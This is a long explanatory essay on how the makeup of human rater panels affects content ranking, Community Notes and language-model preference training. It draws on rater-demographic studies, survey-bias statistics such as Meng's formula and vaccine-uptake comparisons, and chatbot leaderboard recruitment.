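Most notes never reach ordinary users. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Most authors can expect most of their notes not to be rated helpful, and some may give up. The problem isn't entirely new. Of the 15,368 notes contributors wrote in the first 45 weeks, the 2022 algorithm produced final scores for only 5,787, mainly because the rest had too few ratings.

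Some of the missing notes are bad, and some go unrated until people have stopped reading the post. One public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links complaints about slow notes to a new scoring method that X began piloting in November 2025. Quicker scoring won't help if nobody writes a note. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how participation differs between languages, points out that bridging doesn't solve this problem either.

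Other notes are true but fail because they divide people, and Note C could be one of them. A well-sourced note about who won the 2020 US presidential election would fail if enough raters on one side rejected the result. The more closely a false belief follows the main political division, the harder it is for a bridging system to correct, and those beliefs often do the most damage.

Twitter deliberately accepted losing some good notes. Wojcik and colleagues explain that they cared more about keeping bad notes out than letting every good one through, because a bad note could harm the community and Twitter's reputation. *Community Notes* cites early evidence that the notes that appear tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Readers can therefore put some trust in a note, but they can't conclude much from the absence of one.

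That is tolerable when notes supplement other checks, but less so when they replace them. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers with user notes in the United States. *Community Notes*, Meta's guide to the programme, says a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

Bridging would cause a different problem if it ranked a whole feed. X can leave a post without a note, but some post has to come first in a feed. If bridging alone set the order, a video of a rescued dog would probably always rank above an accurate report on abortion law. Users who wanted the report would have to search for it, and the operator would have decided that agreement mattered more than the news, even though it hadn't rated any posts itself.

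## How much the choice of raters changes the result

All these ways of choosing and combining raters assume that the choice affects the ranking. It would have no effect if every group gave the same ratings, and little effect if the differences between groups vanished once a predictor had learned from thousands of ratings. But even small differences in ratings could have a large effect, because a small change in scores can change which post ranks first.

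### Differences between groups

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from a defunct news commenting platform. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people. Raters judged whether each comment was toxic (rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion) and whether it contained an attack on someone's identity, an insult, profanity or a threat.

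In the table below, an odds ratio under 1 means the control pool was less likely than the other pool to apply the label. A large gap means the two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point.

| | Odds ratio, control against African American pool | Odds ratio, control against LGBTQ pool | Comments with a large gap (African American / LGBTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 | 12.4% / 12.5% |
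| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 | 5.7% / 6.2% |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 | 8.5% / 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.5% / 0.4% |

On average, the pools were about equally strict. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would put the control pool at about 9.6%. The ratio of 0.71 for threats is a larger relative difference, but the absolute difference is small because threats are rare. If African American raters saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%.

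The pools differed much more over particular comments than they did on average, because the specialised pools were stricter about some comments and more lenient about others. One commenter wrote that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another wrote of feeling "the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters called that toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. An operator that compared only the pools' overall strictness would have wrongly concluded that it could use any of them.

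Some of the large gaps are probably noise, because averages of five ratings vary a good deal even when all the raters come from one group. Identity was mentioned in 71% of the comments with a large toxicity gap, compared with about half of those with no gap. That is consistent with a real difference between the groups, although any two sets of raters may disagree about comments that mention identity.

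Studies of chatbot safety have used many more raters per item, which makes it easier to separate noise from real disagreement. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked 96 people in the United States and India to judge a chatbot's replies in 990 conversations. About 40 people rated each conversation, answering 24 questions about it. On the study's measure, Indian raters' answers were about twice as far apart from one another as American raters' answers were. Women gave answers that were similar to one another's and significantly different from men's. Answers didn't differ significantly between the two platforms that supplied the raters.

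In about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly over whether the reply was safe. If 22 out of 40 raters call a reply unsafe and 18 call it safe, a majority of three raters picked at random from the 40 would call it safe about 42% of the time. Operators often use three to five raters per item, so on divisive items chance can matter as much as any decision the operator makes about groups. Raters also contradict themselves. Of the 19 people who took part again four months later, 11 changed at least ten of their answers, and one changed 3,199.

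*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes another 350 conversations, all rated by the same 104 Americans. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote among the Black raters would therefore have labelled it unsafe, while a majority vote among the White raters would not.

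That example isn't typical. Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from these studies and found that neither race nor gender clearly affected the ratings once they held the other characteristics constant. Some combinations of characteristics did affect them. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Still, allowing race to interact with the other characteristics improved the statistical model only slightly. On one measure, it raised the share of variation explained by the raters' characteristics and the round of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%. The largest differences were between rounds, and the last round used new conversations, so the content of the conversations may have affected the ratings more than the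 raters' characteristics did.

Whether the raters were specialists seems to have mattered a good deal. Google's own safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The sample was meant to be difficult, so the rate would probably be lower for everyday conversations. Because the experts define the guidelines that raters follow, the crowd was wrong in these disagreements if a rater's job is to apply company policy, but the experts were wrong if the job is to report what the public considers harmful.

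A group's average is also a poor guide to how any one member will rate. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. They estimate that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement on toxicity within each group was low, ranging from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Men and women each scored 0.38, so replacing one woman on a panel with another could easily change a rating as much as replacing her with a man.

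### What the trained system inherits

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate toxicity detector on each pool's ratings to see whether training might lose or weaken these differences. They measured how often each detector scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HateCheck, a published test for hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's detector scored 0.792, the control pool's 0.746 and the African American pool's 0.709. On a general set of news comments, the order was reversed, with the African American pool's detector scoring 0.914, the control pool's 0.903 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.869.

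These scores do not measure how good each pool of raters was. Other raters, who were not recruited for belonging to the groups that the comments discussed, had labelled the news comments, so a model that had learned the LGBTQ pool's standard perfectly would lose marks wherever that standard differed from theirs. There was also only one model per pool, so ordinary variation between training runs might explain part of the gaps.

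The differences are easier to interpret for single comments. One commenter supported gay rights and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control model gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.52 and the LGBTQ pool's model gave it 0.12, so a site that hid everything above 0.5 would have hidden it only if it used the control model. This was among the comments on which the two models differed most. Specialised raters didn't help every group. The African American pool's model was better than the control model at recognising harmless comments containing the word "Muslim", but worse with "gay" and "queer".

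Ali and colleagues did something similar with seven language models, training separate copies on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Everyone had rated answers from the same set, so differences in subject matter couldn't explain the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

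These gaps are not enormous, and Ali and colleagues found that technical choices had stronger effects. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. A five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a yes-or-no scale, which is a reason to hesitate before grouping five ratings into two classes, as Meta does. One training method reduced toxicity about eight times as much as another. The comparison is rough, because the figures for raters are in percentage points and those for techniques are relative. Keeping every rating may also have given the models more training examples. But an operator that recruits its panel carefully could still lose much of the benefit by reducing the ratings to majority verdicts.

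The answers raters choose between can matter even more than who the raters are. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests, and some of the answers reflected different values. For instance, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might want either religious or secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression and away from tradition and security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

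This is a problem for training because raters usually compare answers that a model has written. If all four answers are secular, a devout rater can't express a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a 2024 dataset designed to capture varied opinions. Its 1,500 raters had talked with 21 models about subjects that included their values. The researchers replaced the human ratings with those of a language model that always preferred the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. This simulated a panel about as skewed as possible. Yet after fine-tuning on its choices, the models beat their original versions on that value only about as often as chance would predict.

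To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and repeated the experiment. This time, the retrained models beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. The same automated judge supplied the preferences and graded the results, so these figures show that the models learned the judge's standard, not that people would be happier with them. They also show that changing the raters makes little difference if the answers they compare are all alike.

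Meta, where most of the researchers work, then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Researchers can see how opinions divide over the same answers because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each prompt in PRISM had one rater.

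A ranking operator has an advantage here because its users write the posts and will disagree with one another unprompted. But it still chooses which posts to send to the panel. If it samples only popular posts, the panel's religious and secular raters may see nothing they would judge differently, and the predictor will treat the two groups as if they agreed about everything.

Even when the ratings differ, giving the predictor information about which groups the raters belong to may not help much. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a language model was given a description of each rater's demographics. That model predicted ratings better than models given only the text, but the demographics weren't the reason. Jury learning likewise improved more with each person's past ratings than with information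 about their groups.

### Language models as raters

Operators increasingly use language models as raters, which raises the question of whom those models agree with. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels with those of human raters on whether emails were polite and whether online comments were toxic or offensive. The probability that a model agreed with a human rater stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, whatever the rater's gender, race or education. The models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. By far the best predictor of a model's agreement with a rater was how much people agreed with one another about the item.

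Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data. That seems too reassuring, because they divided people into white and non-white, men and everyone else, and graduates and non-graduates. A split this coarse would miss the opposite tendencies that Homan and colleagues found among South Asian and East Asian women. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, are also old by now.

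*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses finer categories and finds a more consistent pattern. On three of its four datasets, models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. The scores of four small models were almost identical. The models might have learned the same outlook, in which case adding another of them wouldn't give an operator a second opinion. Or the result might reflect the raters more than the models, if young men from Sub-Saharan Africa disagreed with most other raters too.

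Even a model that didn't lean towards any group would hide disagreement if it gave only one verdict. The operator would need to ask it how people's judgments would split, which is a harder question, or go back to asking people.

### How ranking enlarges a small difference

Suppose group A rates post X at 4 and post Y at 3, while group B rates X at 2 and Y at 4. The operator averages all the ratings and puts the post with the higher average first.

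| Group A's share of the panel | Average for X | Average for Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 | Y |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.4 | Y |
| Two-thirds | 3.33 | 3.33 | Tie |
| 70% | 3.4 | 3.3 | X |
| 80% | 3.6 | 3.2 | X |

The harm from a skewed panel depends less on the size of the skew than on whether it crosses the tipping point at which the top post changes. If 60% of users belong to group A, a representative panel puts Y first, but a panel with 70% from group A puts X first. That skew changes each post's average by no more than 0.2 points, yet every user sees a different post at the top. If the users were evenly divided, an equally skewed panel, with 60% from group A, would do no harm because Y would still come first.

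Group A prefers post X by 1 point and group B prefers post Y by 2, so X comes first once group A makes up more than 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds, of the panel. If both groups prefer the same post, no mixture of the two can change the order.

The effect is enlarged mostly because the post with the higher score always gets first place. If the operator instead showed each post first in proportion to its average score, X would get 46% of the first places with an even panel and 53% with a panel that was 80% group A. Ranking by score turns that difference of seven percentage points into a change from none of the first places to all of them.

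Averaging also hides who disliked a post. With the 80% panel, X averages 3.6, which looks as if everyone mildly approved, although a fifth of the raters gave it a 2. If there are plenty of posts like X and like Y, posts like X will fill the top of everyone's feed, just as documentaries came first even for the comedy fans. Ali and colleagues point out that the usual method of training language models has the same flaw, because it fits one scoring model to everybody's preferences and so favours the majority.

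The longer the list of candidates, the more a slight bias matters. Suppose half the posts are in a style that group A likes and half in a style that group B likes, and the two sets are equally good. Scores in each set follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A skewed panel leads the predictor to score every post in group A's style 0.25 points too high. Group A's style then takes up this much of the feed:

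| Posts the system shows | Share in group A's style |
|---|---|
| Best-scoring half | 60% |
| Best-scoring 10% | 71% |
| Best-scoring 1% | 80% |
| Best-scoring 0.1% | 85% |

The average scores of the two sets differ slightly, but a user who sees only the top of the list would hardly see group B's style.

Random errors become a problem in the same way. If 1,000 posts all deserve a 3, and the predictor's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the top post will have a predicted score of about 4.6, because it is the one the system overrates most. With only ten posts, the top predicted score would be about 3.8, so a larger pool raises the top post's predicted score without making the post any better.

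The choice of raters affects language models more than feeds, because training can steer a model towards answers that the rating predictor overrates, including kinds of answer that no rater saw. If the raters tended to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the model will learn to sound confident. A feed can only choose from posts that somebody has written, but its authors can see which posts do well and may write more like them over time.

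People whom a system serves badly may stay away, like the families who never joined the travel app, and the system then learns even less about them. *Whose?* gives the example of an AI assistant for reviewers of scientific papers, where a 10% bias in sampling could become a 40% gap in performance after one round of this. The numbers are made up to illustrate how such a loop would work, so they don't show how often one occurs.

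There is much less experimental evidence on whether ranking systems enlarge the differences between raters than on the differences themselves. Jury learning changed 14% of decisions, but partly because it also predicted ratings better. The gaps of 3 to 5 points between Ali and colleagues' models suggest that training doesn't always turn a moderate difference between groups into a huge one. The argument that ranking systems enlarge differences is strongest for rankings with many candidates and few visible places, where it follows from arithmetic.

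### Looking after the worst-off group

An operator worried about this can use a max-min objective instead of maximising the average, so that the system tries to maximise the lowest score any group would give. Suppose there is also a post Z, which both groups rate at 3.3.

| | Group A | Group B | Average, even panel | Average, 80% group A | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2 |
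| Post Y | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Post Z | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Averaging never puts Z first, because either X or Y always averages at least 3.33, while max-min puts Z first whatever the mixture of raters. With max-min, the operator doesn't have to get the proportions of the panel right, as long as it has enough ratings from each group to know what that group thinks. This is a considerable advantage when the operator can't tell how skewed its panel is.

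Max-min may give most people something they like less. If 80% of users belong to group A, choosing Z over X lowers the average rating from 3.6 to 3.3. If 99% do, the average falls from 3.98 to 3.3, and 1% of users have in effect overruled everybody else. Like bridging, max-min tends to favour posts that nobody minds over posts that some people love.

Ranking posts by their lowest rating from any group also gives a great deal of power to whichever group rates lowest. If a third group never rates anything above 2, and the others never rate anything below 2, the third group's ratings alone determine the order. Its members might be badly served, or they might just rate harshly. The operator could adjust for harshness by comparing each rating with that group's usual rating, but this would also hide a group's dislike of nearly everything it sees. Members who understood the rule could exploit it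 by marking down every post except their favourites.

Small groups are also a problem, because if a panel of five has only one member from group B, the operator has only that person's rating to judge group B's opinion of the post. Max-min would let that rating decide the order whenever it was the lowest, even if the rater had misread the post. A predictor that pools ratings across many posts would be steadier, but only if it had enough ratings to learn from.

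Someone also has to define the groups. In the chatbot studies, South Asian women reported more problems than White raters, while East Asian women reported fewer. If an operator treated all Asian women as one group, their average might be close to everyone else's, and an operator applying the max-min rule would then see no group to protect. Smaller groups would avoid this but leave fewer raters in each.

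A feed has many places to fill, so its operator can divide them between groups. If group A is an 80% majority, the operator could give eight places out of ten to group A's favourites and two to group B's. Both groups' tastes would still be represented, and a small group couldn't dictate the order. This works less well for search results, where most of the attention goes to the first few places, and it doesn't work at all for deciding whether to delete a comment.

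### Where the choice hardly matters

For many items, an operator could get the same result from almost any careful raters. Most people recognise a swear word, and Goyal and colleagues' rater pools differed widely over profanity and threats in fewer than 1% of comments. That figure is low partly because most comments contained neither, which left the raters little to disagree about, and because toxicity was rated on a four-point scale and the other labels on a three-point scale.

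In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people read each everyday scenario and chose the better of two actions, such as one that showed a particular trait and one that didn't. Across about 23,000 judgments, people of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to favour the action that showed the trait. These groups could still have disagreed about particular scenarios. Goyal and colleagues' pools were also about equally strict on average but disagreed sharply about particular comments.

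An operator can't tell from averages alone whether its choice of raters matters. It can test this by recalculating the ranking of its own items with each group's ratings counting for somewhat more or less, and seeing which items enter or leave the top places. If a film review stays first whether young raters make up a third of the panel or two-thirds, the operator needn't worry much about their exact share, but it needs to know who its raters are if the same change moves a report about a police shooting from first place to fortieth.

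## Why panels fail to represent the people they stand for

An operator usually forms a panel in stages. It invites people, some of them accept, some of those pass a test, and some of those are still rating posts six months later. Even if the operator invites people at random, the panel can become less representative of its target population at every later stage.

### How a panel drifts

Take an app with 100,000 users, half of whom enjoy long articles. These readers are slightly easier to reach than other users and slightly keener on the work. With invented figures, the panel might develop like this:

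| Stage | Readers who get through | Others who get through | Readers left | Others left | Readers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | | | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| The operator can reach them | 90% | 80% | 45,000 | 40,000 | 53% |
| They accept | 3% | 2% | 1,350 | 800 | 63% |
| They pass screening | 60% | 50% | 810 | 400 | 67% |
| The operator doesn't remove them for disagreeing | 90% | 75% | 729 | 300 | 71% |
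| They stay for six months | 60% | 45% | 437 | 135 | 76% |

No stage favours readers by more than three to two, yet they end up with about three-quarters of the panel.

Large public surveys lose people who can't be contacted and people who don't answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes an online survey run by the US Census Bureau during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Bureau had a mobile number or email address for only about 81% of the households on its list. It invited roughly a million people, and about 75,000 answered. An app can contact its current users more easily, but not the people who gave up on it. If it asks for ratings in the middle of a session, it will also reach someone who opens the app 20 times a day far more often than someone who opens it once a week.

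Screening removes more people, sometimes for good reason. Raters have to understand the question, and Anthropic and its partner had practical reasons to exclude people who had never read about or discussed AI. But each requirement also changes whom the panel can represent.

Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues can do the most damage. For example, a panel of 100 people answering yes-or-no questions about posts might have 70 members from a majority and 30 from a minority. The two groups agree about 60% of the posts and give opposite answers about the rest. If the operator dismisses anyone who matches the majority's answers less than 75% of the time, careful members of the minority lose their jobs because they match only 60% of the time, while a member of the majority who answers a third of the questions at random stays because they still match about 83% of the time.

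When raters can legitimately disagree, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a predictor against each rater separately and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against the majority's answer. In the example, a predictor that always gives the majority's answer would score 88% if everyone rated carefully. If the operator then dismissed the raters in the minority, the score would rise to 100% without any improvement in the predictor, because the people it served badly would be gone.

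An operator can catch careless raters without penalising anyone for their opinions, for instance by repeating a question or looking for copied text. It also needs to keep checking the panel as people leave, much as Facebook promised to do with its community reviewers.

### What long hours do to a panel

Reflective rating makes this problem worse because it takes more time. If a survey takes one tap, perhaps 20% of the readers in the example and 16% of the other users would answer it (these figures are again invented), so the readers would give 56% of the answers. If the job takes four hours a day, as Facebook's Feed Quality Panel did, perhaps 2% of the readers and 0.5% of the others would accept, and the readers would hold 80% of the places. A person with two jobs or a small baby can answer a one-tap survey but can't rate posts all afternoon.

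Free time probably also affects what people value on reflection. Someone with a free evening may decide a long investigation was worth reading, while someone with ten spare minutes may sensibly prefer a summary. A panel of people with plenty of time would overstate how much everyone else wants the long version. Asking many people for one slow judgment each would exclude fewer busy people than asking a few for hundreds each, but the operator would have to train far more raters.

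The work may also change the raters. A rater who judges 60 stories a day sees about 15,000 in a working year. They could easily become quicker to spot a misleading headline, and more tired of a common joke, than an ordinary user.

Raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes this hypothesis, along with some predictions and an audit method to look for the change, but reports no data on raters. The evidence it cites on strain comes mainly from content moderation, and shows that the working conditions can harm people but not that the harm changes their ratings.

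A larger panel might not help, as the paper's arithmetic shows. If raters make a fifth of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the whole dataset shifts toward comforting answers by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points. Adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't reduce that shift.

Shared conditions can also make raters' judgments more alike, so each extra rater adds less information. The standard correction in surveys divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between members' answers. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the panel provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations because nobody has measured the correlation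 among people who rate language models.

The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open language model and measure how their answers respond to distress. It could show whether the proposed measures are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused the results. Testing that would require either a controlled experiment or records of what individual raters had seen and how their choices changed, which AI companies and their contractors don't usually publish.

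People's judgments of the same models can also change over time. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

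The same voters seem to have become harsher over time, although they can be identified only by network address, which several people may share. But people who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so the experience of voting can't be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues think that better models elsewhere raised everyone's expectations. If so, the voters may have changed along with the public and still represent it as well as before, but their old ratings would be out of date.

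As voters' standards rose in 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. An operator that asks raters which of two posts is better should therefore have less trouble with drift than one that asks whether a post is good enough. Unchanging reference items can also help correct for drift. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's general harshness. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A ranking operator could do something similar by mixing the same few posts into every month's batch, provided its raters didn't remember them.

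### Why a million volunteers can be worth a hundred

It is tempting to think that a large enough panel will be accurate even if its members chose themselves. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error:

panel average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between joining the panel (1 for people who join and 0 for everyone else) and the rating a person would give.
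- f is the share of the population that joins.
- σ is the standard deviation of the ratings in the population, which is larger when people disagree more.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds regardless of how people joined. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance of joining and rating, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of joining is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f).

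Suppose an app has 100 million users, of whom one million volunteer, and the correlation is 0.01. Then f is 0.01, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × σ, or about 0.1σ. A random sample of n people typically has an error of σ/√n. The two errors are equal when √n is about 10, so the million volunteers give about the same error as 100 people chosen at random.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between liking a post and joining the panel can noticeably change who joins. If half the users like a post and half don't, it corresponds to about 1.1% of the first group joining and 0.9% of the second. The panel then contains 550,000 people who like the post and 450,000 who don't, which gives an estimate that 55% of users like it. The usual margin of error for a million answers is about 0.1 percentage points, so the operator would be very confident in an estimate that was wrong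 by 5 points.

A panel of 1,000 recruited in the same way, with the same imbalance, would estimate the average about as accurately as 90 random respondents. The other 999,000 volunteers add almost nothing to that accuracy, though they do let the operator collect ratings of many more posts.

The operator can't find ρ by studying its panel, because the panel contains only people who joined. It needs the true answer from another source, such as an election result. Meng used the 2016 presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support to a large survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

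COVID-19 vaccination provided another check, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues compared its count of American adults who had received a first dose with three surveys:

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users, run with Carnegie Mellon University | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
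| Census Bureau | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios and Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them missed, so the smallest survey's size wasn't what made it accurate. The CDC's count could be wrong too, but Bradley and colleagues tested errors of up to 10% in it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* made a similar comparison in India and found an average error of 37% in the Facebook-based survey and 14% in a survey about a tenth of its size.

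The Facebook survey's designers thought this was the wrong test. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they explain that they built the survey to detect trends and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate correlated at about 0.8 with the official ranking. They calculated that a random sample would need thousands or tens of thousands of people, depending on the week, to match this, far more than ten. They also object that Meng's formula covers only averages and assumes that people's answers are accurate.

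Bradley and colleagues reply to part of this in their paper. The survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias wasn't steady. But they too found that its ranking of the states had become fairly accurate by May.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's point matters for ranking systems, which also need the right order more than the right average. A panel that rates every post half a point too high produces the same order as a perfect one. But the people who join a panel are likely to differ from other users in which posts they like, as well as in how generous they are. If they rate long articles half a point too high and videos correctly, articles will move up relative to videos, though the panel might still rank articles against each other quite well. An operator therefore has more reason to trust its panel's ranking of similar posts than its ranking of different kinds of posts.

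Clicks have the opposite weakness. They measure something other than what users would approve of on reflection, but they represent the users very well. The operator records clicks for nearly all users, so f is close to 1 and the formula gives almost no error.

### Leaderboards that anyone can vote on

Public leaderboards for language models rely heavily on people who choose to take part. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but it is hard to tell whom those voters represent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a release of about 136,000 votes and notes that it includes no demographic information. The paper could group voters only by the language of their prompts, most commonly English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

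Smaller leaderboards have reported more about their voters. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes one for Basque, open to any speaker of the language. About 1,680 people took part over 14 days, and most had at least a bachelor's degree. The French government runs another, and *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's users tend to be already interested in AI. Publicity through schools and public institutions reinforces this. Visitors may also write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing a real problem, so even a typical person's votes might not reflect how they would judge the models in ordinary use.

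Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to recruit a more representative panel for a leaderboard called HUMAINE. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They recruited separately from 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topics but had to send at least three messages before judging. The researchers removed less than 1.6% of the sample for low effort, such as pasting the same message repeatedly.

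Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it dropped from second to tenth. Models with nearly equal scores will change places by chance in any group, but that alone wouldn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. A leaderboard whose voters were mostly young could easily mislead a company choosing an assistant for pensioners.

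HUMAINE's participants were also volunteers, who had all signed up with Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies and employs HUMAINE's researchers. A 70-year-old who does online studies for £9 an hour is probably more comfortable with technology than most people of 70, and weighting by age can't correct for that. The results also don't show how Chatbot Arena's ranking would change with representative voters, because HUMAINE changed the task and the questions as well as the people.

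### Weighting, quotas and pay

Weighting, which Meta applies to its video survey, can correct an imbalance that the operator knows about. Suppose 40% of an app's users are graduates, but 80 of its 100 raters are. The operator can give each graduate rater a weight of 0.5 and each other rater a weight of 3, which makes the panel match the users (80 × 0.5 = 40 and 20 × 3 = 60).

The weighting makes the average less stable, because it now depends mostly on 20 of the 100 raters. When the weights average 1, the standard formula for the effective number of raters divides the actual number by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9, or 2, so the average is about as stable as one from 50 equally weighted raters. The weights in the Census Bureau's survey varied much more, and reduced its 75,000 answers to the equivalent of about 16,000, before accounting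 for any remaining bias.

Weighting also works less well for a panel than for a survey, because only a few raters see each post. If five people from this panel rate a post, there is about a one in three chance that all of them are graduates (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and weighting can't make up for the missing non-graduates. If exactly one of the five is a non-graduate, weighting makes that person's rating count for 60% of the result.

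Quotas avoid this by reserving places in advance, for example by requiring three non-graduates among every five raters. But the operator would still be choosing from the non-graduates who volunteered, and they may not be typical of non-graduates. Meng's analysis suggests that neither method removes selection bias completely unless the operator knows how likely each person was to join, which it almost never does.

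Spending money and effort on recruitment can achieve more. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of home addresses and lent a tablet and an internet connection to those who had none. Only 21 of the 995 people in one round had been offline, but leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, further from the truth. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted that round using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. So most of the difference came from how Ipsos found its respondents rather than how it weighted them.

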